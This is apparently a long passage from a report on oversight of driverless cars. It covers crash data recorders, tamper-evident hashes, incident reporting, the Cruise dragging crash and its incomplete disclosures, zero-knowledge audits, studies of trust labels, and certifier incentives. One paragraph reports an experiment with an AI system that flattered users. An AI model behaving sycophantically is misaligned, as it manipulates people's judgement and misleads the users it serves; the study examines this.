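Drafters of the next rules for event data recorders have also argued over how often to take measurements. In March they chose ten a second over two, after manufacturers complained of the burden and regulators said that accident investigators needed the detail. A car travelling at 25 mph covers 5.6 metres between measurements at two a second, and 1.1 metres at ten a second. At the lower rate, a log might not show whether the car braked before or after it reached a crossing. GlobalAutoRegs reports that governments and industry still disagreed about the rates for some data at the group's June meeting.

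### Protecting the record and tying it to a software version

A company that holds a record can change it. The usual defence is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. A car could send the regulator the hash of its crash record within a minute of the crash. The company would keep the data, but the regulator could detect any later edit by recalculating the hash when the file arrived. If each record also contained the hash of the previous one, the regulator could detect a record missing from the middle of the log.

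A hash shows only that the file has not changed since the car calculated it. If the car's clock was wrong or a camera was out of alignment, the hash will still match the bad data.

Fire can also destroy the records. In February 2026 the drafting group had not decided whether the storage must resist fire, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). The rules let manufacturers store the data away from the vehicle, which would protect it from a battery fire but leave the surviving copy on the company's own servers, making a hash filed with the regulator more important.

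The software version is easy to record, but it can easily be overlooked. If 20 taxis brake late for cyclists over a month and 18 of them were running the same release, a regulator knows to investigate that release. Without the version numbers, the reports look like unrelated incidents in a large fleet.

Investigators can also use the recorded software version to replay a crash. This matters most when a single AI model does all the driving, because even a complete log may show only the images that went in and the steering commands that came out. An investigator can run the same release on the recorded data to see whether it repeats the mistake, then change one thing at a time. For example, if the car failed to brake for a cyclist on a wet road, but the software brakes in the replay once the reflections are removed, the reflections probably contributed to the crash. Replays require the company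 to keep every release it has used and the car to save all the data the software received, including data other than images. Each replay shows only what mattered in that scene, so the investigator would need many more replays to learn how the software handles reflections in general.

### Remote assistants and the ethical black box

A remote assistant's answer to a driverless car may partly explain a crash. If the car asks whether it may pass a stopped fire engine, for example, its own log may show only that it received permission. If the assistant's picture arrived two seconds late, a pedestrian walking at normal speed would be almost three metres from where the assistant saw her.

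A useful log would therefore contain the car's question, the images the remote assistant saw, the delay, the answer, and what the car did with the answer. It would also identify the assistant by a code, so that an auditor could tell whether mistakes came from a tired or badly trained person or from a badly designed screen. The first versions of the UN texts do not cover remote assistance, which GlobalAutoRegs lists among the subjects for future work. Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to make companies state in every crash report whether they had used remote assistance or remote operation.

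Alan Winfield, a roboticist, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, argued more broadly in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. The box would continuously store what the machine's sensors detect and relevant information about its internal state, but would make no ethical judgements itself. Its records would help investigators find out why a machine acted as it did and who should answer for it, though Winfield and Jirotka cautioned that the box could not guarantee an explanation.

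Their recorder would capture events that nobody thought of as triggers, such as a car hesitating for a minute in front of an ambulance. It would also collect far more data, much of it about bystanders. The DSSAD (Data Storage System for Automated Driving) is cheaper and more private, but its usefulness depends on how well its designers guessed which events would matter.

### Reporting after deployment

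Detailed recordings stay in the car or with the company until someone asks for them, so regulators also need reports they don't have to request. Under the draft UN texts, a manufacturer must promptly notify the authority of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and report periodically on wider trends. A draft guidance document supplies templates and explains the thresholds for critical occurrences, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

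American carmakers think these thresholds would include trivial cases. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) objects that "medical attention" could include buying a bandage at a pharmacy. It adds that the need for a tow truck is a poor sign of severity, because minor sensor damage can leave an automated car unable to drive. Both criticisms are sensible, although a bandage may be the only visible sign of a serious software mistake. The Alliance prefers the thresholds NHTSA already applies.

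NHTSA has required crash reports from companies with automated vehicles since 2021 under a Standing General Order, which it loosened in 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They report lesser ones monthly, and only if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA asked for three more years of authority to collect the reports and described the modified requirements as less burdensome and more sharply focused on safety-critical information.

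NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was within its permitted operating conditions, and the written account of what happened. The agency still sees these items, but everyone else may learn only that a taxi and a cyclist collided at a certain junction. Outside researchers need the written accounts to judge crashes one by one, as Teoh and colleagues did, and the software version to tell whether the latest release is worse than the previous one.

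The case for withholding the written account of a crash is weak, because the account describes events on a public street that bystanders could have filmed. A single version number reveals little, though rivals could use a series of them to work out how often a company updates its software. A regulator could give each release its own code and publish that instead of the real number, so that outsiders could still group crashes by version.

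Consumer Reports also wants the reports to include the miles driven with the system engaged and whether the car suffered a relevant fault or began a fallback manoeuvre. In its survey of 2,228 American adults in January 2026, 89% said companies should have to tell regulators about collisions and other incidents that jeopardise safety.

### The Cruise crash

The robotaxi company Cruise had excellent records of the crash that ruined it. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

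Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause, and published their findings in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for an impact on the car's side, so the car moved out of the way of traffic, as it was supposed to after a side impact. A camera had captured the woman's legs the whole time, but the software did not identify her as a person under the car.

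The recording was good enough to reconstruct almost the entire crash. Cruise's staff had seen the video of the dragging by the next morning, and Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees, including senior managers, knew about the dragging before the company met officials that day.

In those meetings, Cruise planned to play the full video and let the officials draw their own conclusions. Its staff did not mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel concluded that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said instead that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the second movement from another government agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. Nobody disputes that Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, or that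 it gave journalists a version of events that ended before the car moved again.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Three penalties followed in 2024: $112,500 from California's utilities commission, $1.5 million from NHTSA, and a $500,000 criminal fine in an agreement with federal prosecutors. The total, about $2.1 million, was trivial for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. The suspension did more damage than the penalties. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

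Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had meant to deceive them. Ten months later, in the agreement with prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Quinn Emanuel had interviewed 88 people and gone through more than 200,000 documents, so its account of who knew what is probably reliable. Its conclusion about intent deserves less weight because Cruise paid for the review.

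The evidence existed, but Cruise decided how to present it to the DMV, so a better recorder would not have helped. A legal power to demand documents would not have been enough on its own either, because officials who believed that the car had stopped for good had no reason to ask what it did next. The remedy is for the regulator to receive the full record of any crash with an injury automatically, within a day, so that no one at the company chooses where the video ends. The DMV and Cruise could then not have disputed what officials had received. The time-stamped events that the UN texts now require would also have helped, because they would have shown a fallback manoeuvre after the collision in one line of text.

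### Who may read the records

Under draft UNECE guidance, wherever the manufacturer stores DSSAD data, people must be able to retrieve the data through an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard, so an investigator does not need the manufacturer's equipment or help. A person in the car can also check on its display whether the automated system was on, although data protection rules may limit access to the exact times.

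Specifying an interface for reading the data leaves open who may read it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft GTR opens the data to "authorized entities" without defining them or stating what legal process they must follow. It also objects to putting location data on the car's screen, and reminds NHTSA that the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. These concerns are serious because a record of when and where a car drove itself also reveals its passengers' movements, and police would use it for purposes unrelated to crashes.

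Access rules can differ depending on who uses the data. Crash investigators need all the data recorded in the seconds around a collision. An injured cyclist needs the same data about her own crash, because otherwise the company she may want to sue controls the main evidence. Researchers can do most of their work with crash reports, mileage and coded version numbers. None of these groups needs passengers' travel histories.

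The Alliance fears that lawyers in American damages suits will obtain safety cases, internal analyses and crash data together, and it wants some protection against courts treating a company's safety analyses as admissions of fault. Aviation has a precedent, since American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits. Protecting internal analyses may well encourage engineers to write frankly about weaknesses, but extending that protection to crash recordings would only hide what happened.

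SAFE, an American energy security group, warns that standardised access to data could expose companies to surveillance, reverse engineering and pressure from foreign governments to hand it over. It wants regulators to collect only a "minimal viable dataset". But such a dataset may leave out information that regulators later find they need. In October 2023, for example, they would probably not have included a car's movements after it had stopped.

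### Proving compliance without showing the data

Cryptography can ease part of the conflict between auditing and protecting trade secrets. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) built a framework for using such proofs to audit AI systems.

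The rain tests show how it could work for a car. A rule allows the taxi to fall short of the 40-metre detection distance in at most six of 600 runs. The company has the 600 distances but doesn't want rivals to learn how well its sensors perform.

1. The company calculates a cryptographic commitment to its list of distances and gives it to the auditor. A commitment works like the hash of a crash record, with random data mixed in so that nobody can guess the contents. From then on, the company cannot swap the list for a better one.
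2. The two sides write the rule as a calculation, C(x, w) = y. Here x is what both can see, namely the commitment, the 40 metres and the limit of six. The secret list is w. The result y is "pass" only if the list matches the commitment and no more than six distances fall short.
3. The company's computer breaks the calculation into additions and multiplications, using remainders after division by a huge prime number p. Steps that do not reduce neatly to arithmetic, such as some of those in neural networks, use a table of permitted inputs and outputs.
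4. The computer encodes all these steps in a polynomial, an expression such as 3x² + 2x + 7 but far longer. If every step is correct, the polynomial satisfies a certain equation at every point. If even one step is false, it can satisfy the equation at only a few points.
5. The auditor's computer checks the equation at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so a false proof survives with a probability of at most d/p. With d at a million and p around 10⁷⁶, that is one chance in 10⁷⁰.

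The company's computer, which acts as the prover, adds random numbers to the polynomial so that the value at the checked point reveals nothing about the distances. In practice, it derives this "random" point from a hash of the proof, and it cannot control the hash's output. This lets it produce one file that any auditor can check later without exchanging messages with it.

The auditor must still take several things on trust. The auditor knows that 600 numbers satisfy the rule, but not that they came from a test track. The company could have made 900 runs and committed to the best 600, unless it had to register each run beforehand. Someone also has to check that the cars on the road run the software that was tested. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which diesel cars behaved differently under test conditions than on the road. A proof about the test software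 would still have been valid in that case. Some proof systems also depend on someone having destroyed a secret number used to set them up.

The computation required is another limit. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested their framework on small models for tabular data and on MobileNet-v2, an image recognition network light enough to run on a phone. A system that drives a car using several cameras is much larger. They consider full proofs best suited to audits on demand, and describe methods that need less computation for continuous use. In one of these, the company commits to every decision its system makes and must prove that a random sample of them is genuine. A sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of exposing a company that falsified 1% of the decisions, but only a 3% chance of catching a single falsified crash record among 10,000 decisions, so every crash record needs to be checked.

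Zero-knowledge proofs are much better suited to routine checks against a known rule than to investigations, because a proof establishes only the specific statement it was built to prove. Cruise could have given the DMV a valid proof that its car had stopped after hitting the woman, and the DMV would still not have known that the car then started moving again.

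## What certificates and labels do to people's trust

Few passengers will read a crash log or check a cryptographic proof. Auditors and regulators do that work, and passengers see a short summary of the result, such as a seal in an app or a star rating. Researchers have tested how labels like these affect trust in AI products, but most of their experiments used imaginary products. Such experiments can show that a label raises trust, but not that it produces calibrated trust, because an imaginary product has no measured trustworthiness to compare people's trust with.

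People also differ in how they can use a certification result. A passenger decides ride by ride, perhaps in a few seconds. A buyer, such as a city choosing a shuttle service, has months and can hire an engineer. An insurer has to predict claims, so it wants crash counts and mileage and has little use for a seal. Pedestrians can't choose whether the car drives down their street, even if they don't trust it.

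### From a seal to a full report

A certifier who has examined how well a taxi detects cyclists in heavy rain could publish the result in several forms.

| Form | Example | What the reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Seal | A "certified" badge in the booking app | What the certifier examined, and whether the taxi barely passed |
| Grade | Four stars out of five | Why the taxi lost a star |
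| Score | 83 out of 100 | How much the rain tests counted towards the total |
| Summary | "Detects cyclists at 40 metres in rain up to a stated intensity; not tested in snow" | Whether the evidence supports the claim |
| Full report | The safety case, the test logs and the auditors' doubts | Very little, after weeks of expert reading |

The fuller forms allow more specific trust, but fewer people will read them. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, some participants worried that technical measurements would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. A certifier can publish every form and link each to the next, so that a passenger sees the grade and a journalist can follow the links to the logs.

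Car safety ratings show how even a simple grade can mislead. NHTSA awards new cars up to five stars in frontal, side and rollover tests. In the frontal test, the car hits a fixed barrier, which resembles a collision with another car of the same weight, so frontal stars are comparable only between vehicles of similar weight. A buyer who sees five stars on a small car and four on a heavy pickup may think she would be safer in the small car if the two collided, when she would probably be safer in the pickup.

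People can read more precision into a number than it has. In the phone study that Fettweis and colleagues cite, customers tended to prefer phones with lower radiation-absorption values. That value is the phone's maximum in a laboratory test, so a phone with a lower value doesn't necessarily expose its owner to less radiation in daily use. Their preference was sensible given what they knew, but the value was a poor guide to what they cared about. A taxi's detection distance on a dry test track could mislead passengers in the same way.

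Published grades also change what sellers do. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which prominent hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and customers to choose cleaner restaurants. Public report cards on healthcare providers also affected behaviour, but some providers responded by choosing which patients to treat. A robotaxi company could likewise raise its grade by avoiding difficult streets, so a grade should include the conditions in which the fleet drove.

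### Experiments with imaginary products

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues surveyed 302 people in Switzerland whose ages and genders matched the census. Each participant chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as diagnosing disease, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss seal with 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Participants rated the same two uses again, this time imagining that the AI had earned the label.

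With the label, average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by about 8 points for the high-stakes uses and 5 for the low-stakes ones. The effect sizes (the average change divided by the spread of individual changes) ranged from 0.27 to 0.51, which is conventionally considered small to medium. People still trusted labeled AI for the high-stakes uses less than unlabeled AI for the low-stakes ones.

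The label's effect may be smaller than the measured gains, because no comparison group gave a second rating without seeing a label. Participants who had just read about a trust label could easily guess which way the researchers expected their answers to change.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), by de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, avoids this problem by choosing at random which participants see a label. The label was either a simple seal that gave only the verdict or a detailed one that added the seven requirements for trustworthy AI drawn up by a European Commission expert group. The first two experiments concerned an invented system that screens job applications, and the third added invented systems for university admissions, music and television series. Participants rated on 7-point scales how competent the system was, how honest and well-meaning it was, and how strongly they intended to use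 it.

| Participants | Label | Competence | Honesty and goodwill | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128, mostly young, recruited online | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 232, recruited the same way | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| The same 232 | Detailed | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| 846, resembling the UK population | Detailed | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

The figures are gains over a group that saw no label. The third experiment deserves the most weight because it had the largest and most representative sample, and it found much smaller effects than the second. Even those effects may arise partly because the comparison group lost trust when the researchers explicitly told them the system had not received a label. The label worked about equally well for high and low stakes, which contradicts Scharowski and colleagues' finding that it mattered more when the stakes were high.

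The detailed seal raised trust more than the simple one, by about half a point on competence. But participants could learn from the seven requirements only which topics the certifier had covered, not how well the system had done on any of them. People may therefore trust a longer label more even when the extra text contains no evidence about the product. A certifier that wants calibrated trust should use the extra space to report how well the system did.

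A grade can also lower trust. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a traffic-light label and some without, to 100 people in Germany and Austria. Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose or fell with the label's colour, and participants would pay more for a product with a better label. Advertising slogans made no difference. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly reacted more strongly to both green and red labels.

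Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random and set no thresholds for earning them. Her participants used the labels as intended, in that their trust closely followed the ratings, but they would have responded the same way to worthless ratings.

Other studies found weaker effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals generally did not affect trust in AI systems, although trust did rise among participants who trusted the issuing institution. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* describes a possible "tipping point", above which a system already seems so trustworthy that a label does not increase trust. If that holds for robotaxis, a seal would raise trust little in a familiar company and most in a new one with no record, so a mistaken verdict would mislead people most about new companies.

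The way researchers present labels may explain part of the disagreement. Scharowski et al. and de Almeida et al. explained the label shortly before asking about trust, whereas a rider in a hurry may not notice the seal in an app or know what it means. Labels probably have less effect in everyday use than in these experiments.

Experiments on cars are scarce. The preregistered study *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) compared how the two words affected people's judgments of automotive AI, including how much they blamed it and how confident they would feel using it. Neither word came from a certifier, and the cars' quality did not vary. It is still unknown how much a real certificate would change people's willingness to ride in a driverless taxi, or whether it would lead them to choose a safer one.

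### Experiments in which quality varied

Erlei and colleagues built a small market with good AI systems, which were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, which were right 15% of the time. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake or a skin image showed cancer. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, and they earned 30 coins for a correct answer.

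Some participants saw an accuracy badge on each system. Every good system had a high rating, but so did a third of the bad ones, just as a product can do well in a laboratory test and fail elsewhere. People with badges earned about 36 more coins per ten decisions than people without them when three of the ten systems were bad, and about 24 more when six were bad. When nine were bad, three of the four highly rated systems were bad, so the gain was only 8 coins, which could have been chance.

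The badges helped people choose between systems but did not change how often they delegated. With or without badges, participants used AI too little when most of the systems were good and too much when most were bad. In Lee and See's terms, the badges improved the resolution of people's trust without correcting its overall level. A robotaxi grade might similarly move riders from a worse company to a better one without helping them decide whether to take a robotaxi at all.

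People still delegated too little when they had better information. Another 30 participants could identify a good system with certainty, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. The researchers expected unaided people to be right only about 55% of the time. The participants earned about a fifth less than if they had always delegated. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may be overconfident, want to stay in control or still distrust AI. Some passengers will presumably refuse a driverless taxi for the same reasons, even if they accept that it is safer.

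In a 2026 experiment, Wischnewski, Scharmann and colleagues varied whether an AI system was certified and how reliable it was. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, reports that 644 people used the system to identify bacterial infestations. Before trying it, people with a certified system trusted it slightly more than those with an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). After they had used it, its reliability affected their trust most, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect.

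Poor performance disappointed people more when the system was certified, which lowered their trust further. But certification also helped users of unreliable systems follow correct advice more often. To rely on a system well, users must also reject its wrong advice.

This self-correction is reassuring for a tool that makes frequent, visible mistakes. It would work much less well for fatal crashes, which are too rare for passengers to learn from. If a certifier wrongly passed a dangerous car, passengers' smooth trips would seem to confirm the certificate, so the trust it created could last longest for the risk they are least able to check.

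Experience with a system can also weaken the effect of a negative label. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with an AI system that tended to flatter them. Explicit warnings about the flattery reduced trust in the system's performance by about 0.11 standard deviations and moral trust by 0.16 to 0.18. Only disclosing that it was an AI had no detectable effect. People who saw the warnings still felt just as understood, and the system influenced them just as much.

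Pfeuffer's red labels had a clear effect, but her participants had never used the products and had little else to judge by. A passenger who has taken 50 pleasant rides may ignore a warning that the taxi detects cyclists poorly in fog. If the danger is serious, a regulator should therefore stop the service in fog rather than rely on passengers to heed a label.

### Misread labels, unlabelled rivals and distrusted issuers

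People may trust a seal as evidence of something its issuer never checked. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people about the Digital Trust Label. Eleven understood its security criteria roughly as the issuer meant them, and eight understood its reliability criteria, but only two correctly guessed what "fair user interaction" covered. Some noticed that the label included no measure of how often the AI gave the right answer, and warned that this omission could encourage "blind trust".

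A passenger could likewise mistake a seal from an audit of a company's safety procedures for a finding about how often its cars crash. Small print would not help much. The issuer could instead show a draft of the seal to a few hundred riders, ask what they think the auditors examined, and rewrite it until most of them answer correctly. A seal that reads "Auditors checked how this company manages safety. They did not measure its crash rate" would be duller than one that reads "Certified safe", but harder to misread.

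Labels also affect how people rate products that don't carry them. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues had every participant rate a second, unlabeled system. Those who had seen a label on the other system rated the unlabeled one's competence at 3.92 on average, compared with 4.21 among those who had seen no labels. Their intention to use it was also lower, at 3.03 against 3.32.

Whether that loss of trust is deserved depends on why the label is missing. If the product failed an audit, people should trust it less. If a small company has not yet paid for an audit, the missing label is weak evidence about the product's safety. Scharowski and colleagues point out that people cannot tell these cases apart when the seal is voluntary. In Pfeuffer's experiment, people rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow light, so a company that hid a red light would be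 rated better than it deserved. She therefore argues for compulsory labels with several levels.

A compulsory label helps people choose only if it has more than one level. If every robotaxi on the street must have government approval, riders can't use an approval badge to judge which company is safer. The badge might still reassure a visitor from a country with no such rule.

A seal can even reduce trust in the company that displays it. In *Why So Skeptical?*, an online experiment on website seals with 757 participants, consumers who were sceptical of a seal were more likely to suspect manipulation, mistrusted the provider more and felt less protected. Misuse gives people reason to be suspicious. Scharowski and colleagues note that some products carry the CE mark, which is supposed to indicate compliance with EU rules, without meeting the standards. They add that extra quality labels introduced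 in response have confused consumers further.

### Trust in institutions or in documents

The same seal can reassure one person and leave another unmoved, so trust in the issuer may matter more than the label's contents. In *The Sanction of Authority* (2021), Knowles and Richards make a similar but broader argument about public trust in AI. They observe that most research concerns people who knowingly use a particular system. The general public encounters AI everywhere, often without knowing it, and cannot evaluate each system. But people can judge whether institutions set rules for AI and visibly enforce them.

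On this view, documentation matters because outside auditors need it to hold companies to account. Publishing more of it will not win the public's trust directly, because hardly anyone will read it. Knowles and Richards attribute public distrust of AI largely to weaknesses in such oversight, so they would expect a new regulator with real powers to do more for trust than many well-written safety summaries.

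Wischnewski and colleagues found that a seal worked for people who trusted its issuer. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award a label, 49% of participants named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. However, people who trust a certifier may be more trusting in general, and a stated preference for a government label does not prove that such a label would change anyone's behaviour.

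Other results are harder to reconcile with the argument. De Almeida and colleagues attributed their label to an unnamed foundation specialising in AI trustworthiness, and participants' trust rose even though they knew nothing of the foundation's record. They seem to have responded to a sign of oversight without considering how good the overseer was. In Erlei and colleagues' market, participants used accuracy ratings to avoid bad systems even though they saw no sign of a regulator, so people can use brief information about a product when they have money at stake.

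Knowles and Richards are probably right about people who are not choosing a product, but less so about people who are. A passenger comparing two taxi apps may well use a clear grade. Someone who never uses either will base her opinion on whether the authorities seem to be in control.

Researchers could test this directly by giving some people a company's safety documents, showing others a regulator suspending a dangerous fleet, and asking both groups how much they trust driverless cars in general. If Knowles and Richards are right, the suspension should raise trust in the remaining companies more than the documents do. But it might instead frighten people by showing them that driverless cars can be dangerous, and so reduce trust, at least at first.

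Even if the argument correctly explains where trust comes from, it doesn't show whether that trust is justified. A regulator can gain public trust by looking strict while missing the most dangerous faults.

### Riders' reviews and news reports

People can learn about a system's reputation without any certifier, from riders' ratings, friends' stories and journalists' reports of crashes. Riders are good judges of what happens inside the car. They notice hard braking, long waits and awkward drop-off points, and they may see the car run a red light or pass too close to a cyclist.

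Their ratings contain almost no information about serious crashes. Suppose a company provides a million five-mile trips, each with one passenger who rates it out of five. There would be about 3 injury crashes at Waymo's rate and about 19 at the human rate. If each crash turned a five-star rating into a one-star rating, the two averages would differ by about 0.00006 of a star. If one trip in 50 started late and lost a single star, the average would fall by 0.02, more than 300 times as much, so a rider who picked the company with the higher rating would be choosing the more punctual one.

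Reviews also come from a biased group. People who fear driverless cars never ride in them, and those who have a frightening trip may not come back, so the remaining riders are increasingly the satisfied ones. People outside the car can't rate the trip, so a passenger looking at her phone could give five stars to a ride that forced a cyclist off the road.

Reviews would be more useful for safety if companies investigated the problems they describe instead of averaging the ratings. Ten riders who report that a car hesitated halfway across the same junction may have found a real fault, even if all ten gave the ride four stars. Companies could send such reports to the regulator with the software version and location, and the regulator could then ask for the recordings.

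News reports can expose rare events that ratings don't show, but people tend to remember how many crashes they have read about rather than how many miles the cars drove. At Waymo's average injury-crash rate, the 100 million miles its cars drove in the first half of 2026 would have produced about 67 injury crashes, or one every three days. If the fleet doubled its mileage while its crash rate fell by 30%, there would be about 94 in six months, or one every two days. If a newspaper covered every crash, readers would get the impression that the cars were becoming more dangerous, even though they had become safer.

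The opposite can happen with a small fleet. A company that has driven only a million miles may have no injury crashes to report even if its cars are as dangerous as human drivers. The chance of this is about 2% at Waymo's human benchmark and 28% at the lower benchmark of Teoh and colleagues. Good press for such a record would mostly reflect the company's low mileage. Journalists could reduce both errors by reporting the fleet's mileage and the human crash rate alongside each crash.

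Journalists also depend on what companies choose to release. Cruise's account to journalists of its 2023 crash left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. An independent certifier with access to the records could correct such an account, whereas reviews and ordinary reporting might never do so.

### People who never chose the risk

Labels work mainly by helping people choose, so they do little for a pedestrian, who can't choose which taxi approaches her crossing and couldn't read a badge on its door in time to act on it. Passengers who choose between companies for their own safety won't necessarily protect her either. Suppose one company's taxis have better airbags and another's detect pedestrians sooner. A grade based only on injuries to passengers would lead people to choose the company with the better airbags.

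NHTSA's overall star rating is based on frontal, side and rollover tests, which measure the safety of people inside the vehicle, not pedestrians or cyclists. A robotaxi certifier could publish separate results for pedestrians and cyclists, which would let a city compare how well companies protect them. But their main protection has to be the strict minimum standards that Fettweis and colleagues called for.

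A pedestrian's trust still affects her safety, because she has to decide when to step into the road. The taxi in the rain example needs about 21 metres to stop from 25 mph. If publicity about certified cars led her to believe that they always stop, she might step out when one was 15 metres away, and it would hit her even if its sensors and brakes worked perfectly. Public information should cover what the cars cannot do, including the distance they need to stop on a wet road.

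A company's liability insurer pays when the company is legally responsible for injuring a pedestrian, so it has a financial reason to read the full report and charge more for a fleet that detects people poorly. The prospect of higher premiums gives the company a reason to improve even if its passengers never ask about pedestrians. This incentive is weaker for near misses, which produce no claim, and for crashes in which the pedestrian is legally at fault, even if a better car would have avoided her.

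## Why certifiers and auditors give wrong verdicts

A seal can raise people's trust in a product whether or not anyone examined the product properly, so the harm a seal can do depends on how often certifiers pass products that should fail. Some certifiers do this because they take bribes or fear losing a client. Honest auditors also pass some of these products because they examine too little or believe what the maker tells them.

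### What a certificate is worth

Suppose 80% of driverless systems are safe enough to deserve a pass, and a certifier passes 95% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. Of 1,000 systems, 800 are safe, and 760 of those pass. Another 200 are unsafe, and 20 of those pass. The certifier therefore issues 780 certificates, of which 760 are deserved. Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation in probabilities:

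P(safe | certified) = (0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10) = 0.76 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 97.4%.

If the certifier instead passes 60% of the unsafe systems, 120 of them get certificates, and the chance that a certified system is safe falls to 0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.12) ≈ 86.4%.

That figure is still high mainly because 80% of the systems were safe to begin with. The lenient certifier's certificate raises the probability that a system is safe by about 6 percentage points over what a passenger could have assumed without it, while the strict certifier's raises it by 17. A randomly chosen certified system is also five times as likely to be unsafe if the lenient certifier approved it. Passengers would struggle to notice the difference, because most systems approved by either certifier are safe.

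A certifier's leniency matters more when fewer systems are safe. If only half are safe, a pass from the strict certifier is correct 90.5% of the time, while a pass from the lenient one is correct 61.3% of the time. False passes therefore do the most harm in a new industry with many weak entrants.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) derives from the same rule that a certificate is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy companies obtain it more often than untrustworthy ones do. In a voluntary scheme, this depends on who applies as well as on who passes. Suppose every maker of an unsafe system applies to the lenient certifier, hoping to reassure customers, but only half the makers of safe systems do. The certifier then passes 380 safe systems and 120 unsafe ones, so a passenger who chooses a certified system has a 76% chance of getting a safe one, which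 is lower than if they ignored the certificate and chose at random.

### Payment and shopping

In some American states, private garages test cars' exhaust emissions. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) notes that an inspector may pass a failing car because a reputation for easy passes brings in customers. Drivers can find out which garages are lenient and go there, so this can happen without bribes.

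An auditor with a few large clients has more to lose from each one than an auditor with many small clients. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for advising it, according to ForHumanity's *Auditing AI and Autonomous systems*. Refusing to approve Enron's accounts would have put both fees at risk. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. A certifier of driverless cars might have only five or ten possible clients, so losing one could also take away a large share of its income.

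Shopping for a certifier can produce false passes even when every certifier is honest. Suppose each one wrongly passes 10% of unsafe systems and their mistakes are independent. A company with an unsafe system that can hide its failures has a 19% chance of passing if it tries two certifiers (1 − 0.9²) and a 41% chance if it tries five. If every company did this, the share of certified systems that are safe would fall from 97.4% to 95.5% with two certifiers and 90.7% with five. In practice, certifiers who use the same methods tend to miss the same faults, which weakens the effect, but a company that already knows which certifier is lenient needs only one attempt.

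*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) combines these pressures in a model of the agencies that rate bonds. An agency gets an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad, then proposes a rating. The company selling the investment pays only if it chooses to publish that rating. Some investors allow for the agency's motives, while others take ratings at face value. If a highly rated investment fails, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency inflates a rating when the extra fee is worth more than the expected damage to its reputation.

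In this model, two agencies can serve investors worse than one, even though two ratings could contain more information, because the seller can choose to buy only the favorable one. Agencies are also more likely to inflate ratings when more investors are trusting, when failures are less likely to expose the agency, and when the client is a large or repeat customer.

All of these conditions could apply to driverless cars. Passengers can rarely tell when a verdict is inflated, fatal crashes are rare, and a certifier would depend on a few big companies for years. But the model leaves out regulators who read the full evidence, and a robotaxi company that needs a licence must satisfy them as well as its passengers.

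Manufacturers have some room to shop for a lenient certifier even when governments grant the approvals. Members of the UN's 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer has some choice about which country's authority to approach. An authority might have reason to be lenient if it earns fees from approvals or if its government wants to attract the industry.

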